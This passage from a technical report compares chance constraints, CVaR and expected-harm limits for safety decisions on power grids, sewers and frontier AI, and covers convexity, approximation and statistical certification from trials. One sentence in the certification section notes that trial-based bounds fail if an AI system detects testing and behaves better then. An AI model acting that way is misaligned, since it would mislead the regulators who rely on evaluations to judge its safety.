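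Defenders of limit lines can answer that this consistency test is too demanding, since CVaR also fails it. In the earlier example of two independent systems, each had a worst-1% average of 80, but the pair's worst-1% average was about 101 instead of 160. Supporters of CVaR see this as a benefit of spreading risk. Anyone who accepts Evans and Verlander's test unmodified must also reject CVaR, and probably every rule except an average. Defenders of limit lines will find it harder to answer the example of the plant that passes while killing five times as many people.

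HSE acknowledges that F-N curves have drawbacks but considers them helpful "if used sensibly", and it treats the line as an outer limit. Below the line, a company must still make improvements unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance for chemical sites valued one prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that companies near the limit might have to spend up to ten times the benefit. A measure that prevents 0.3 expected deaths over a plant's life is worth about £0.5 million, so a company near the limit might have to spend up to £5 million on it. This combines a probability limit with a price on expected harm, so the plant with 5.2 expected deaths a year would come under heavy pressure to improve even though it is within the limit.

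HSE also partly conceded to its critics. Its inspectors had used an index that gave extra weight to large accidents. After researchers questioned that weighting, HSE told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead.

### How much a tail can hide

The importance of severity beyond the threshold depends on how quickly large losses become rare. For many natural and industrial disasters, the probability of a large loss roughly follows a power law, $P(L>x)=(c/x)^a$, where $c$ sets the scale. The smaller the *tail index* $a$, the more common extreme losses are. Value-at-risk is then $c\,\alpha^{-1/a}$, and averaging it over the worst share $\alpha$ gives

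$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha c\,p^{-1/a}\,dp=\frac{a}{a-1}\,\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\qquad(a>1).$$

If the distribution follows a power law with tail exponent $a$ only in its far tail, the ratio of CVaR to VaR tends to $a/(a-1)$ as the share of worst outcomes considered shrinks. This limit is 1.5 for $a=3$, 2 for $a=2$ and 11 for $a=1.1$. For a normal distribution the ratio tends to 1, so a chance constraint misses very little of the severity beyond the threshold.

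If every candidate system has the same tail index, the choice between VaR and CVaR hardly matters, because a limit on one is equivalent to a limit on the other multiplied by a constant. The choice matters more when the indices differ. For example, two grids might both have a value-at-risk of 5 at the 1% level, and so just meet a 1% chance constraint on losses above 5. If one has a tail index of 3 and the other has a tail index of 1.1, their average losses in the worst 1% of cases are 7.5 and 55. Residents who are told only that both grids meet the chance constraint will think they are equally safe.

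At $a=1$, where the average is otherwise infinite, a maximum loss $M$ keeps it finite. With all the remaining probability placed on $M$ itself, the result is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big(1+\ln\frac{M}{\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha}\Big).$$

This resembles the bound on expected deaths because the line $C/N$ is a power law with an index of 1. A grid with a value-at-risk of 5 has a worst-1% average of 20 if the largest possible loss is 100, and about 65 if it is 876,000, the loss if a million customers had no power for a year. Nobody has observed a loss near that maximum, so whether the grid meets a CVaR limit would depend heavily on the maximum assumed. A chance constraint doesn't need that assumption, but it also doesn't measure the risk of a year without power, which residents would face under either rule.

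### When a violation is unavoidable

Some systems can't avoid violations. Many old cities have combined sewers, which carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipes, and a heavy enough storm makes them overflow into rivers. The probability of an overflow is then 100% under every plan for operating the valves, so a chance constraint can't distinguish a good plan from a bad one.

*On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (Chapman, Fauß and Smith, 2021) uses an example based on this problem, with two storage tanks that each have a maximum acceptable water level. As with the delivery robot, the method averages the largest violation over the worst share of cases, here the furthest the water in either tank rises above its acceptable level during a storm. Using the largest value makes sense because the water level determines how fast water leaves the tank, and so how much the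 pipes downstream must carry at once. Building those pipes for the worst conceivable storm could be too expensive, and averaging over different shares of the worst storms gives designers a range of pipe sizes to consider.

For example, suppose one plan lets the water rise 5 centimetres too high in 4% of storms, and another lets it rise a metre too high in 2%. An overflow is half as likely under the second plan, but the average excess height in the worst 5% of storms is 40 centimetres, compared with 4 centimetres under the first.

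Chapman's earlier method gave only an upper bound on the average, whereas this one computes it exactly, under some technical conditions. It uses the reserve formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. It fixes a reserve, finds the plan that minimizes the expected amount by which the worst water level exceeds that reserve, and then searches for the best reserve. This requires tracking the highest level so far as well as the current levels. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that this extra information limits the method to small problems.

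### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

The same choice arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses thresholds that directly set how much risk is too much. Such a threshold can pair one level of severity, such as 1,000 deaths, with a maximum probability, or it can consist of several such pairs on an F-N diagram. In this report's terms, each pair is a chance constraint.

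Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that trigger safety measures. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now because risk estimates are unreliable.

Other researchers use expected harm, perhaps without meaning to endorse that rule over the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether they state their risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability, which is expected harm. One company's framework, which scored 0% on this criterion, describes a biological threat that "could cause millions of deaths" but gives no probability. A company that stated a full set of severity and probability pairs would still not have stated a product. A limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year would permit either a one-in-a-million chance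 of 1,000 deaths or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death. A series of limits for different severities could treat these two risks very differently.

In practice most companies use neither formula. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that companies usually use capability thresholds as proxies for the probability and severity of harm. This makes safety measures harder to justify, because the danger a capability poses depends on who wants to misuse it and what defences exist. They list tying the criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms as an open problem. They also doubt that cost–benefit analysis suits such uncertain, high-stakes decisions, which counts against relying on expected harm alone.

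A modest way to start is to assess a limited number of scenarios, with thresholds specific enough for different evaluators to reach the same verdict, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends. A short list is easier to assess, but a threshold for each scenario can miss differences in severity beyond it, as a single chance constraint can. If the scenario is "an attack that kills at least 1,000 people", an attack that kills a million counts as the same scenario unless the list has a separate entry for it.

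When Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts hadn't settled on a standard, and it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Participants at the AI Action Summit also pointed to the difficulty of setting aviation-style probabilities for advanced AI systems, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

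Surveys could help narrow the dispute by asking people whether they would pay more to prevent one accident that kills 1,000 people than to prevent 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. If they would not, expected deaths would be enough, and a steeper line or a CVaR limit would need another justification, such as doubts about the world model. In the studies in HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, researchers took a step in this direction by asking people, as citizens, about the principles that should guide life-saving decisions.

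Researchers can test whether probability limits push harm into the worst cases. They could give AI controllers the same simulated power grid and budget, impose a different rule on each, and compare the size of the blackouts above the threshold. If the blackouts were about equally large under every rule, Basak and Shapiro's result would matter much less outside finance.

The tail index is harder to estimate. Power companies can use decades of blackout records, though even these include few of the largest blackouts. Frontier AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so for now any estimate of how much worse a violation could get would rest mostly on expert judgment.

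## Convexity and the cost of computing a safe decision

Comparing three finished systems takes a few lines of arithmetic, whichever measure of harm the residents choose. Engineers usually have the harder task of finding the cheapest design that meets the safety requirement among infinitely many, such as all the combinations of output levels for a few hundred generators. Whether a computer can find it depends largely on whether the problem is convex.

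A requirement is convex if blending any two designs that meet it always gives another design that meets it. If the cost is convex too, an algorithm can find the best design by making small improvements until none is left. This works because if a better safe design existed, a small step towards it would also be safe and would lower the cost. Without convexity, the algorithm may stop at a design that costs less than all similar designs but far more than the best one. Limits on expected harm and CVaR often keep a problem convex, while chance constraints often make it non-convex.

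### A gap between two safe decisions

Suppose the company has to fix the power $x$ that it sends along a line tomorrow, in hundreds of megawatts, before it knows the weather. On a hot day the line overheats if it carries more than 1. On a cold day the town at the far end needs at least 2. Both kinds of day are equally likely, and the residents accept a 50% chance of a violation. (Nobody would choose that tolerance in practice, but it keeps the example small.)

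Any $x$ up to 1 is safe on a hot day, and any $x$ of 2 or more is safe on a cold day, so all of these values meet the chance constraint. Values strictly between 1 and 2 are unsafe on both kinds of day, so the constraint excludes them. If the company proposes 1 and the residents propose 2, the midpoint, 1.5, is certain to cause a violation.

For the matching CVaR condition, let $Z$ be the amount by which $x$ misses the day's requirement. It is $x-1$ on a hot day and $2-x$ on a cold day, and a negative value means there is room to spare. The worst 50% of outcomes is simply the worse of the two days, so the condition is

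$$\max(x-1,\;2-x)\le 0.$$

This requires $x\le1$ and $x\ge2$ at once, which is impossible. The gap has gone, but so has every other decision. (An empty set counts as convex.)

If the residents relax the condition to let the worst half miss by up to 1 on average, it permits every $x$ from 1 to 2, which is the gap plus its two endpoints. A cap of 0.5 on expected harm, counting only the misses, permits the same range. So the chance constraint and the two averages lead to nearly opposite decisions here. Under the averages, the company should compromise between the two kinds of day, but under the chance constraint it should protect one kind and abandon the other, and sending no power is as acceptable as sending 1.

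### When a chance constraint is convex

Some chance constraints have no gap. The best-known case is a linear requirement $a^\top x\le b$, where $x$ lists the decisions and the uncertain coefficients $a$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\bar a$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The chance constraint is then equivalent to

$$\bar a^\top x+\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}\le b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$, or 2.33 for a tolerance of 1%. The left side is the average load plus a safety margin.

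This constraint is convex if $\varepsilon$ is at most one half. The standard deviation of a weighted average of two plans is never more than the same weighted average of their standard deviations, so the margin is convex as long as its multiplier isn't negative. For example, suppose two wind farms feed the same line. Each unit scheduled from either farm delivers one unit on average, and the farms have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10%. At a 1% tolerance, scheduling 100 units from one farm requires a line capacity of about 123, while scheduling 50 from each requires about 116. With a tolerance above one half, the multiplier would be negative, and plans with more variable outcomes would need a smaller margin.

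András Prékopa found a much larger family of convex cases. A distribution is *log-concave* if the logarithm of its density is concave, which gives it a single peak and tails that shrink at least exponentially. *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Shen and Jiang, 2021) lists the normal, exponential and uniform distributions among the examples. If the uncertain quantities have such a distribution, and the safe combinations of decision and outcome form a convex set, then so do the decisions that meet the chance constraint. This is because the probability of a safe outcome is an integral of a log-concave function, and integrating over the outcomes leaves a log-concave function of the decision (Stanford slides).

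The weather distribution in the power-line example isn't log-concave, because it has two separate possibilities. The power laws that describe many disasters aren't log-concave either, although Shen and Jiang present an extension with a weaker condition that some power laws meet.

Even when the permitted set is convex, the probability may be too hard to compute. *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (Nemirovski, 2012) gives the example of a linear requirement with many independent, uniformly distributed coefficients. The permitted set is convex for tolerances up to one half, but no algorithm can compute the probability to high precision in a reasonable time unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly). *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) suggests that a single linear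 requirement with normal uncertainty may be the only case that is easy to solve.

### Choosing which scenarios to fail

Engineers can avoid the difficult integral by working with a list of $N$ equally likely scenarios, such as simulated years of weather. Computing the probability of a violation is then a matter of counting. What remains is to decide which scenarios the design may fail. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe the standard formulation, which gives each scenario a switch $z_i$:

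$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimize}\quad & c(x)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & Z_i(x)\le M z_i \quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,N,\\ & \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N z_i\le\varepsilon,\qquad z_i\in\{0,1\}.\end{aligned}$$

Here $c(x)$ is the cost, $Z_i(x)$ is the miss in scenario $i$, and $M$ is a number at least as large as any possible miss. The design must meet the requirement in scenario $i$ if $z_i=0$, but may miss it by any amount if $z_i=1$. The last line limits the share of scenarios in which $z_i=1$.

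Problems with such switches are called *mixed-integer programs*. With 100 scenarios and a tolerance of 5%, there are about 75 million ways to choose which five scenarios may fail. With 2,000 scenarios at the same tolerance, the number of ways to choose 100 has more than 170 digits. Geng and Xie cite theorems showing that optimizing under a chance constraint is strongly NP-hard in general and that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an objective value within any fixed multiple of the optimum.

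These theorems concern the worst cases, and good software often does much better. Küçükyavuz and Jiang summarize an experiment on 36 planning problems, each with 2,000 or 2,500 scenarios, in which a firm had to hire enough servers of various types to meet uncertain demand. The plain formulation solved none of them within an hour. A method that split each problem into scenarios and used tighter bounds solved all but two, typically in 3 to 35 minutes. That is fast enough for a yearly planning decision but too slow for an AI that adjusts a grid every minute.

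Solvers make progress by first letting the switches take fractional values. The smallest permissible $z_i$ is then $\max(Z_i,0)/M$, and the last line becomes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max(Z_i(x),0)\le\varepsilon M.$$

This constraint caps expected harm above the threshold. It is convex when each $Z_i$ is, but it is looser than the chance constraint. With $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $M=100$, a design that exceeds the threshold by 1 in every scenario satisfies it.

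### Why the averages stay convex

Expected harm is convex whenever harm is a convex function of the decision in each scenario. Convexity means that the harm from a weighted average of two decisions is at most the same weighted average of their harms. If this inequality holds in every scenario, it also holds for the average over scenarios.

For CVaR, recall the formula in which the company chooses a reserve $b$ and pays $b+E[\max(L-b,0)]/\alpha$. This cost is convex in the design and the reserve together, and choosing the cheapest reserve for each design leaves a convex function of the design alone. With $N$ equally likely scenarios, a cap $k$ on CVaR becomes

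$$b+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\le k,\qquad w_i\ge L_i(x)-b,\qquad w_i\ge0.$$

Each scenario adds a continuous variable $w_i$ instead of a binary one. If costs and harms are linear in the decision, the problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve even with many thousands of scenarios.

The violation probability does not satisfy the inequality because it does not depend on how large a violation is. In the power-line example, it is 50% at $x=1$ and at $x=2$, but 100% at $x=1.5$.

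All this depends on harm being convex in the decision, and often it isn't. *CC-VPSTO* (Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) has a robot arm cross a conveyor belt while a box moves randomly along it. The arm can pass in front of the box or behind it, but a path halfway between the two may go straight through it. Here the set of paths that a CVaR limit allows has a gap too. Decisions about whether to build a power station aren't convex either. Nor is harm convex in a neural network's weights, though developers still adjust them by gradient-based training.

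Brudermüller and colleagues kept the chance constraint. They estimated the probability of a collision from random samples, made the limit on that probability stricter to allow for sampling error, and searched for a good path with a method that doesn't need convexity. The method was fast enough to replan while the robot moved. Their proof that the path is safe assumes that the choice of path doesn't depend on the samples. This isn't strictly true when the robot uses those samples to choose the path, but the method worked reliably in their experiments.

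### From a step to a hinge

CVaR is a common convex substitute for a chance constraint. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) proved in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* that no other substitute in a natural class is less strict.

Let $Z=L-t$ be the harm minus the threshold, so that a violation means $Z>0$. The probability of a violation is the average of the 0-or-1 step function described earlier. To get a convex condition, replace the step with a convex function $\psi$ that is never negative, never decreases, equals 1 at zero and exceeds 1 above zero. Since $\psi$ is never below the step, every positive number $s$ gives

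$$P(Z>0)\le E\big[\psi(Z/s)\big].$$

If the right side is at most $\varepsilon$ for some $s$, the design meets the chance constraint. The problem stays convex when $s$ is optimized along with the design.

The lower $\psi$ is, the less the right side overstates the probability. But a convex function can't fall below a line that touches it. If $\psi$ has slope $k$ just to the right of zero, then $\psi(z)\ge1+kz$ everywhere, and since $\psi$ is never negative,

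$$\psi(z)\ge\max(1+kz,\,0).$$

The function on the right is a hinge, flat at zero and then rising in a straight line. When $k$ is positive, the hinge satisfies all the conditions on $\psi$, so it is the best choice. (If $k$ were zero, $\psi$ would be at least 1 everywhere and the bound would be useless.) Its slope doesn't matter, because changing $s$ has the same effect, so take $k=1$. The condition becomes $E[\max(1+Z/s,0)]\le\varepsilon$. Multiplying by $s/\varepsilon$ and writing $b=-s$ turns it into

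$$b+\frac1\varepsilon E[\max(Z-b,0)]\le0.$$

Minimizing the left side over $b$ gives the CVaR of $Z$, so the best condition in the class is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L-t)\le0$, or equivalently $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)\le t$.

The theorem covers only substitutes that average a single function of this kind, so other methods may do better. It shows that CVaR is closer to the chance constraint than the other substitutes in this class, but the remaining gap could be large.

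For a normally distributed variable, the CVaR constraint is modestly stricter than the chance constraint. At a 1% tolerance, the chance constraint requires the threshold to be at least 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the CVaR constraint requires 2.67. If the error in forecasting demand has a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, the company needs about 34 megawatts more reserve to meet the CVaR constraint, which lowers its probability of a shortfall from 1% to about 0.4%.

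Replacing the hinge with an exponential function raises the margin to 3.03 standard deviations. Engineers sometimes accept the larger margin because the average of the hinge can be hard to compute when many uncertain quantities add up. The exponential of a sum is a product, so if the quantities are independent, a computer can average each factor separately. Nemirovski notes that CVaR seems to have an exact formula only when the outcomes form a known list of moderate length, and that estimating it by simulation becomes impractical when the tolerance is very small.

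Suppose the engineers know only the means and covariances of the uncertain quantities, and want a single linear requirement to hold under every distribution with those means and covariances. Küçükyavuz and Jiang report that the chance constraint and the CVaR limit are then equivalent, and both are convex. Both require a margin of $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations, or 9.95 at a 1% tolerance.

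### Requiring safety in every sampled scenario

In the *scenario approach*, engineers draw $N$ random scenarios and look for the cheapest design that is safe in all of them. This requires no switches and no formula for the distribution. If each scenario's requirement is convex, so is the whole problem. With enough scenarios, the design will probably meet the chance constraint on outcomes that weren't in the sample.

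Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a bound by Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi on how many scenarios are enough. With $n$ decision variables, and a chance of at most $\delta$ that the sample misleads the engineers, it suffices that

$$N\ge\frac{2n}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{12}{\varepsilon}+\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}+2n.$$

For 200 variables, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, this gives 285,063 scenarios. Almost all of them come from the first term, which grows with the number of variables. An optimizer that can adjust 200 settings has many ways to find a design that happens to suit the sample. Higher confidence requires relatively few extra scenarios, since reducing $\delta$ to one in a million adds only about 1,800.

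A smaller tolerance requires far more scenarios. At $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the same formula gives about 561 million. Power grids need tolerances of this order. Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart (2024), in *Optimization under rare events*, cite a European goal that grid reserves should be insufficient at most once in 20 years. Operators buy these reserves by the hour, so the permitted probability of a shortfall is below $10^{-5}$ for each purchase.

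The bound is also conservative. Nemirovski and Shapiro tested it by dividing one dollar among 65 assets to maximize the profit that the portfolio would reach with 95% probability. The formula required 14,684 scenarios. The resulting portfolio had a target profit of 5.6% and missed it in only about 0.1% of simulations, although the requirement allowed 5%. By trial and error, they cut the number of scenarios to 550, which raised the target profit to 6.7% and the share of simulations that missed it to about 4%. But this kind of tuning requires a reliable measurement of the actual risk, which is hard to get when the tolerance is very small.

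### ALSO-X and the limits of approximation

A method called ALSO-X uses expected harm to find a design and the chance constraint to check it. It starts with a budget and finds the design within that budget that has the smallest expected miss, which is a convex problem under the usual conditions. It then computes the probability that this design violates the requirement. If that probability is within the tolerance, the method lowers the budget. Otherwise, it raises it. Each step halves the range of budgets left to search.

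Suppose the company buys reserve power at a fixed price, its forecast errors are normally distributed, and the chance of a shortfall must not exceed 1%. A budget for 2.5 standard deviations of reserve leaves a 0.6% chance of a shortfall, so ALSO-X lowers the budget. A budget for 2.2 leaves a 1.4% chance, so ALSO-X raises it. The search settles at 2.33, the exact solution to the chance constraint, whereas CVaR would have required 2.67.

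Jiang and Xie (2020) prove in *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+* that ALSO-X always does at least as well as CVaR when the requirements are convex in the decision and the set of available decisions is convex. The proof fails when some decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to build a power station.

No such guarantee holds relative to the true optimum. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2022) studies CVaR, ALSO-X and the union bound, which splits the tolerance among several requirements. In its setting, the chance constraint must hold for every distribution close to the observed data, where closeness depends on how much probability one would have to move and how far. All three methods can perform arbitrarily poorly in this setting, and none is always better than another. This doesn't contradict Jiang and Xie, who assume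 either a known distribution or a different measure of closeness.

One of their examples has only two outcomes. With probability 4%, every available decision violates the requirement, and the best one misses by 1. Otherwise this decision has a margin of 1 to spare. With a 5% tolerance it meets the chance constraint, but its average miss over the worst 5% of outcomes is

$$\frac{0.04\times1-0.01\times1}{0.05}=0.6,$$

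so the CVaR condition rejects it, along with every other decision. Their method for ALSO-X finds the exact optimum here. In another two-outcome example, CVaR is exact and ALSO-X finds nothing.

CVaR is also harder to apply when there are several requirements, such as limits on both blackouts and voltage. Applying it to the largest miss requires putting customer-hours and volts on a common scale, and the permitted designs depend on that scale, whereas the chance constraint doesn't depend on units. Chen and colleagues point out that searching for the best scale makes the problem non-convex again. The union bound has a similar problem, because the best way to split the tolerance among the requirements is usually hard to find, so engineers often split it equally.

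### What near-certainty costs

In *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Deo and Murthy (2025) ask how much more generating capacity a power company would need to halve the chance of excess demand, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. They show that the answer depends mainly on how quickly extreme values of each uncertain quantity become rare.

The required margin is easy to calculate for a single uncertain demand. If demand above the average is normally distributed, halving the allowed failure probability from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 raises the margin from 3.09 to 3.29 standard deviations, or about 6%. If it follows a power law with a tail index of 2, the same change raises the margin by 41% (a factor of $\sqrt2$). Reducing the probability from one in 1,000 to one in a million raises the normal margin by about half and multiplies the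 power-law margin by almost 32.

The earlier comparison of CVaR with value-at-risk also applies to costs. Deo and Murthy prove that as the tolerance shrinks, the relative extra cost of CVaR becomes negligible for light-tailed risks, but CVaR remains more expensive by a constant factor for heavy-tailed risks. For one uncertain quantity, the margins compare as follows.

| Tolerance | Chance constraint, normal | CVaR, normal | Extra margin, normal | Extra margin, power law with index 2 |
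|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 15% | 100% |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 4.48 | 5% | 100% |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 6.16 | 3% | 100% |

Blanchet and colleagues found the same pattern in problems where a company maximizes profit. If the tail index is $a$, a company under the CVaR limit can earn only a fraction $1-1/a$ of the best profit possible under the chance constraint as the tolerance approaches zero. This fraction is the inverse of the ratio of CVaR to value-at-risk given earlier, and it is only 9% for an index of 1.1. With the scenario approach, the fraction shrinks towards zero for such risks if engineers draw the standard number of scenarios.

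Deo and Murthy also suggest a remedy that takes little computation. In the problems they study, the CVaR solution is close to a scaled-up copy of the best solution under the chance constraint, so engineers can solve the easier CVaR problem and then scale the design down until it only just meets the chance constraint. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) similarly uses a single scaling factor to reduce the number of scenarios by a polynomial factor. Its guarantee holds in the limit of very rare violations, so engineers would still have to check each design at its particular tolerance.

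With some other common safeguards, the decision becomes extremely costly. Protecting against every distribution with a given mean and covariance requires a margin of 316 standard deviations at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, compared with 4.26 for a normal distribution. Deo and Murthy find that several popular ways of guarding against a mistaken distribution, including the one Chen and colleagues study, lead to decisions with exponentially higher costs. Using what is known about each uncertain quantity on its own avoids most of the extra cost.

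### A tool or a requirement

CVaR is called "conservative" in the literature on approximation because it is compared there with a chance constraint. By that standard, the extra 34 megawatts of reserve are waste that better software should remove. But residents who care how large a shortfall gets may see them as protection they asked for, which they would lose if the design were scaled back to a 1% chance of a shortfall.

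CVaR's convexity is a good reason for engineers to use it when they search for a design, but it has no bearing on whether the residents mind one long blackout more than several short ones. If the residents want a chance constraint, the company can use CVaR to find a candidate design, scale it back and then check the probability of a violation directly. Residents who want a CVaR limit should be able to defend it even if a chance constraint took no effort to compute.

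Computation can still reasonably affect the choice of requirement when no available method finds a good design under the preferred one in time. The residents might then accept a stricter rule or a higher cost, but they should know that the software's limits are the reason. This reason doesn't apply to a regulator who only has to check one finished design, because checking involves no search over designs and so doesn't depend on convexity in the decision.

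## What can be estimated from data and certified by a verifier

A regulator can get evidence about the harm a finished design could cause from trials, real or simulated, or from proofs about a mathematical model. Trials without harm are enough to put an upper bound on the probability of harm. To bound expected harm or CVaR, the regulator also has to know how large the harm could get.

### Thirty thousand trials without harm

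Suppose an AI controller completes $n$ independent trials without causing harm. If each trial has a probability $p$ of harm, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The regulator rules out every $p$ that would make the record less than 5% likely, which leaves

$$(1-p)^n\ge0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 30,000 harmless trials, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that the probability of harm is at most about 1 in 10,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. After a hundred operations without a death, the death rate could still be 3%.

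For a chance constraint, a trial counts as harmless if the loss stays at or below the threshold. About 300 harmless years would support the residents' 1% limit. The scenario approach needs many more samples because the optimizer fits the design to them. Supporting aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying, so test flights alone could not establish it.

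The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. That assumption fails if an AI system can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then. The rule also assumes that the company makes only one attempt. If the company submits 20 versions, each with a probability of harm of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one completes 30,000 trials without harm is about 64%.

The rule can also be too pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose ten independent subsystems each complete $n$ harmless trials. Adding their separate limits of $3/n$ gives a limit of $30/n$ on the sum of their probabilities of harm. But if that sum were above $3/n$, all ten would complete their trials without harm less than 5% of the time, so the regulator can use $3/n$ for the whole group.

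### Why averages need a largest possible harm

A record of trials without harm does not by itself put an upper limit on expected harm. The trials may have missed an outcome with a probability of one in ten million. That outcome adds a ten-millionth of its harm to the expected harm, which could be any amount if there is no limit on how harmful the outcome can be.

In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) tested the textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval on a small model. The model's true average was 1, but it depended on an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Intervals calculated from 500 simulated runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time, which is roughly how often 500 runs include the rare outcome at all.

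A lower limit on expected harm is easier to establish than an upper limit. Budde and colleagues prove that samples of a nonnegative quantity can give a reliable lower limit on its average, and that this limit approaches the true value as the number of samples grows. Trials alone can therefore show that a system exceeds a cap on expected harm, but not that it meets the cap.

This changes if the regulator knows that harm can never exceed some maximum $M$. If the probability of harm is at most $p$, then

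$$E[L]\le pM,\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)\le M\min\!\left(1,\frac p\alpha\right).$$

The second limit holds because at most a share $p/\alpha$ of the worst outcomes can be harmful, each with harm of at most $M$. With 30,000 harmless trials and an $M$ of one million, expected harm is at most 100 and the average harm over the worst 1% of outcomes is at most 10,000.

The table applies these limits to the power grid. For each of the residents' original requirements, it gives how many years without any loss the regulator would need to see to conclude with 95% confidence that the requirement is met.

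| Requirement | Largest possible loss is 876,000 | Largest possible loss is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At most a 1% chance of a loss above 5 | 300 | 300 |
| Expected harm of at most 0.3 | 8.8 million | 1,000 |
| Average of the worst 5% at most 3 | 17.5 million | 2,000 |

The numbers in the first column apply if the whole region could lose power for a year. Those in the second might apply if engineers divided the grid into sections that disconnect automatically, so that a fault can't spread. They would have to prove that the disconnection works, but that could be much easier than simulating millions of years.

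Sometimes the maximum follows from the structure of the system. If a run has a fixed number of steps, Budde and colleagues multiply that number by the most that one step can add. When runs can last indefinitely, they prove that a valid cutoff exists, but it is impractically large even for a model with five states.

The regulator shouldn't treat any of these upper limits as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using cautious upper limits in later decision calculations can backfire. If an old controller has a measured expected harm of 50 and a new one has an upper limit of 100, the new one may be much safer. A regulator who compared the two numbers would reject the new controller for having too few trials.

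### How many samples the worst outcomes need

The zero-failure rule applies only if no trial has caused harm. More general methods work with any record if harm has a known maximum, but they give looser limits.

*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves an upper limit on CVaR that improves on David Brown's (2007) when CVaR is small compared with the maximum possible harm. For 30,000 harmless trials, a maximum harm of one million and 95% confidence, it limits the average harm in the worst 1% of cases to about 40,000, four times the 10,000 given by the zero-failure rule.

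Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller published another method in 2019, which *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) recovers as a special case of a broader one. It allows for the same error in the observed probability of exceeding any level of harm. At 95% confidence the error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}},$$

or about 0.71% for 30,000 trials. Up to 71% of the worst 1% of outcomes might therefore be at the maximum, which gives a limit of about 710,000. A hundred times as many harmless trials would reduce this limit by a factor of ten, but would reduce the zero-failure limit by a factor of a hundred.

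*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) gives upper and lower limits on CVaR for rewards with no known maximum, where the worst outcomes are the smallest and can't fall below zero. Its argument doesn't carry over to harm, where the worst outcomes are the largest. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers unbounded losses, with a limit that depends on the variance instead of a maximum. To use this limit, the regulator has to justify an assumption about how quickly extreme losses become rare.

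Even a simple estimate of CVaR can need far more data than one of value-at-risk. If losses follow a power law with tail index $a$, the standard large-sample formulas imply that estimating CVaR to the same relative accuracy takes about

$$\frac{2(a-1)}{a-2}\qquad(a>2)$$

times as many samples when $\alpha$ is small. To estimate both measures for the worst 1% to within 10%, with 95% confidence, the regulator would need roughly these numbers of samples.

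| Tail index | Value-at-risk | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,200 | 17,000 |
| 2.1 | 8,600 | 190,000 |

The last figure is probably too low, because the large-sample formula needs more samples to become accurate when the index is close to 2. At 2 or below, the variance of the losses is infinite and the formula for CVaR no longer applies, although the one for value-at-risk still does.

### Scoring forecasts against results

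A regulator can compare how well two companies forecast their own risks by scoring each forecast against what happens and comparing the average scores. This works if the correct forecast always has the best expected score. Statisticians call a quantity *elicitable* if a scoring rule with this property exists for it.

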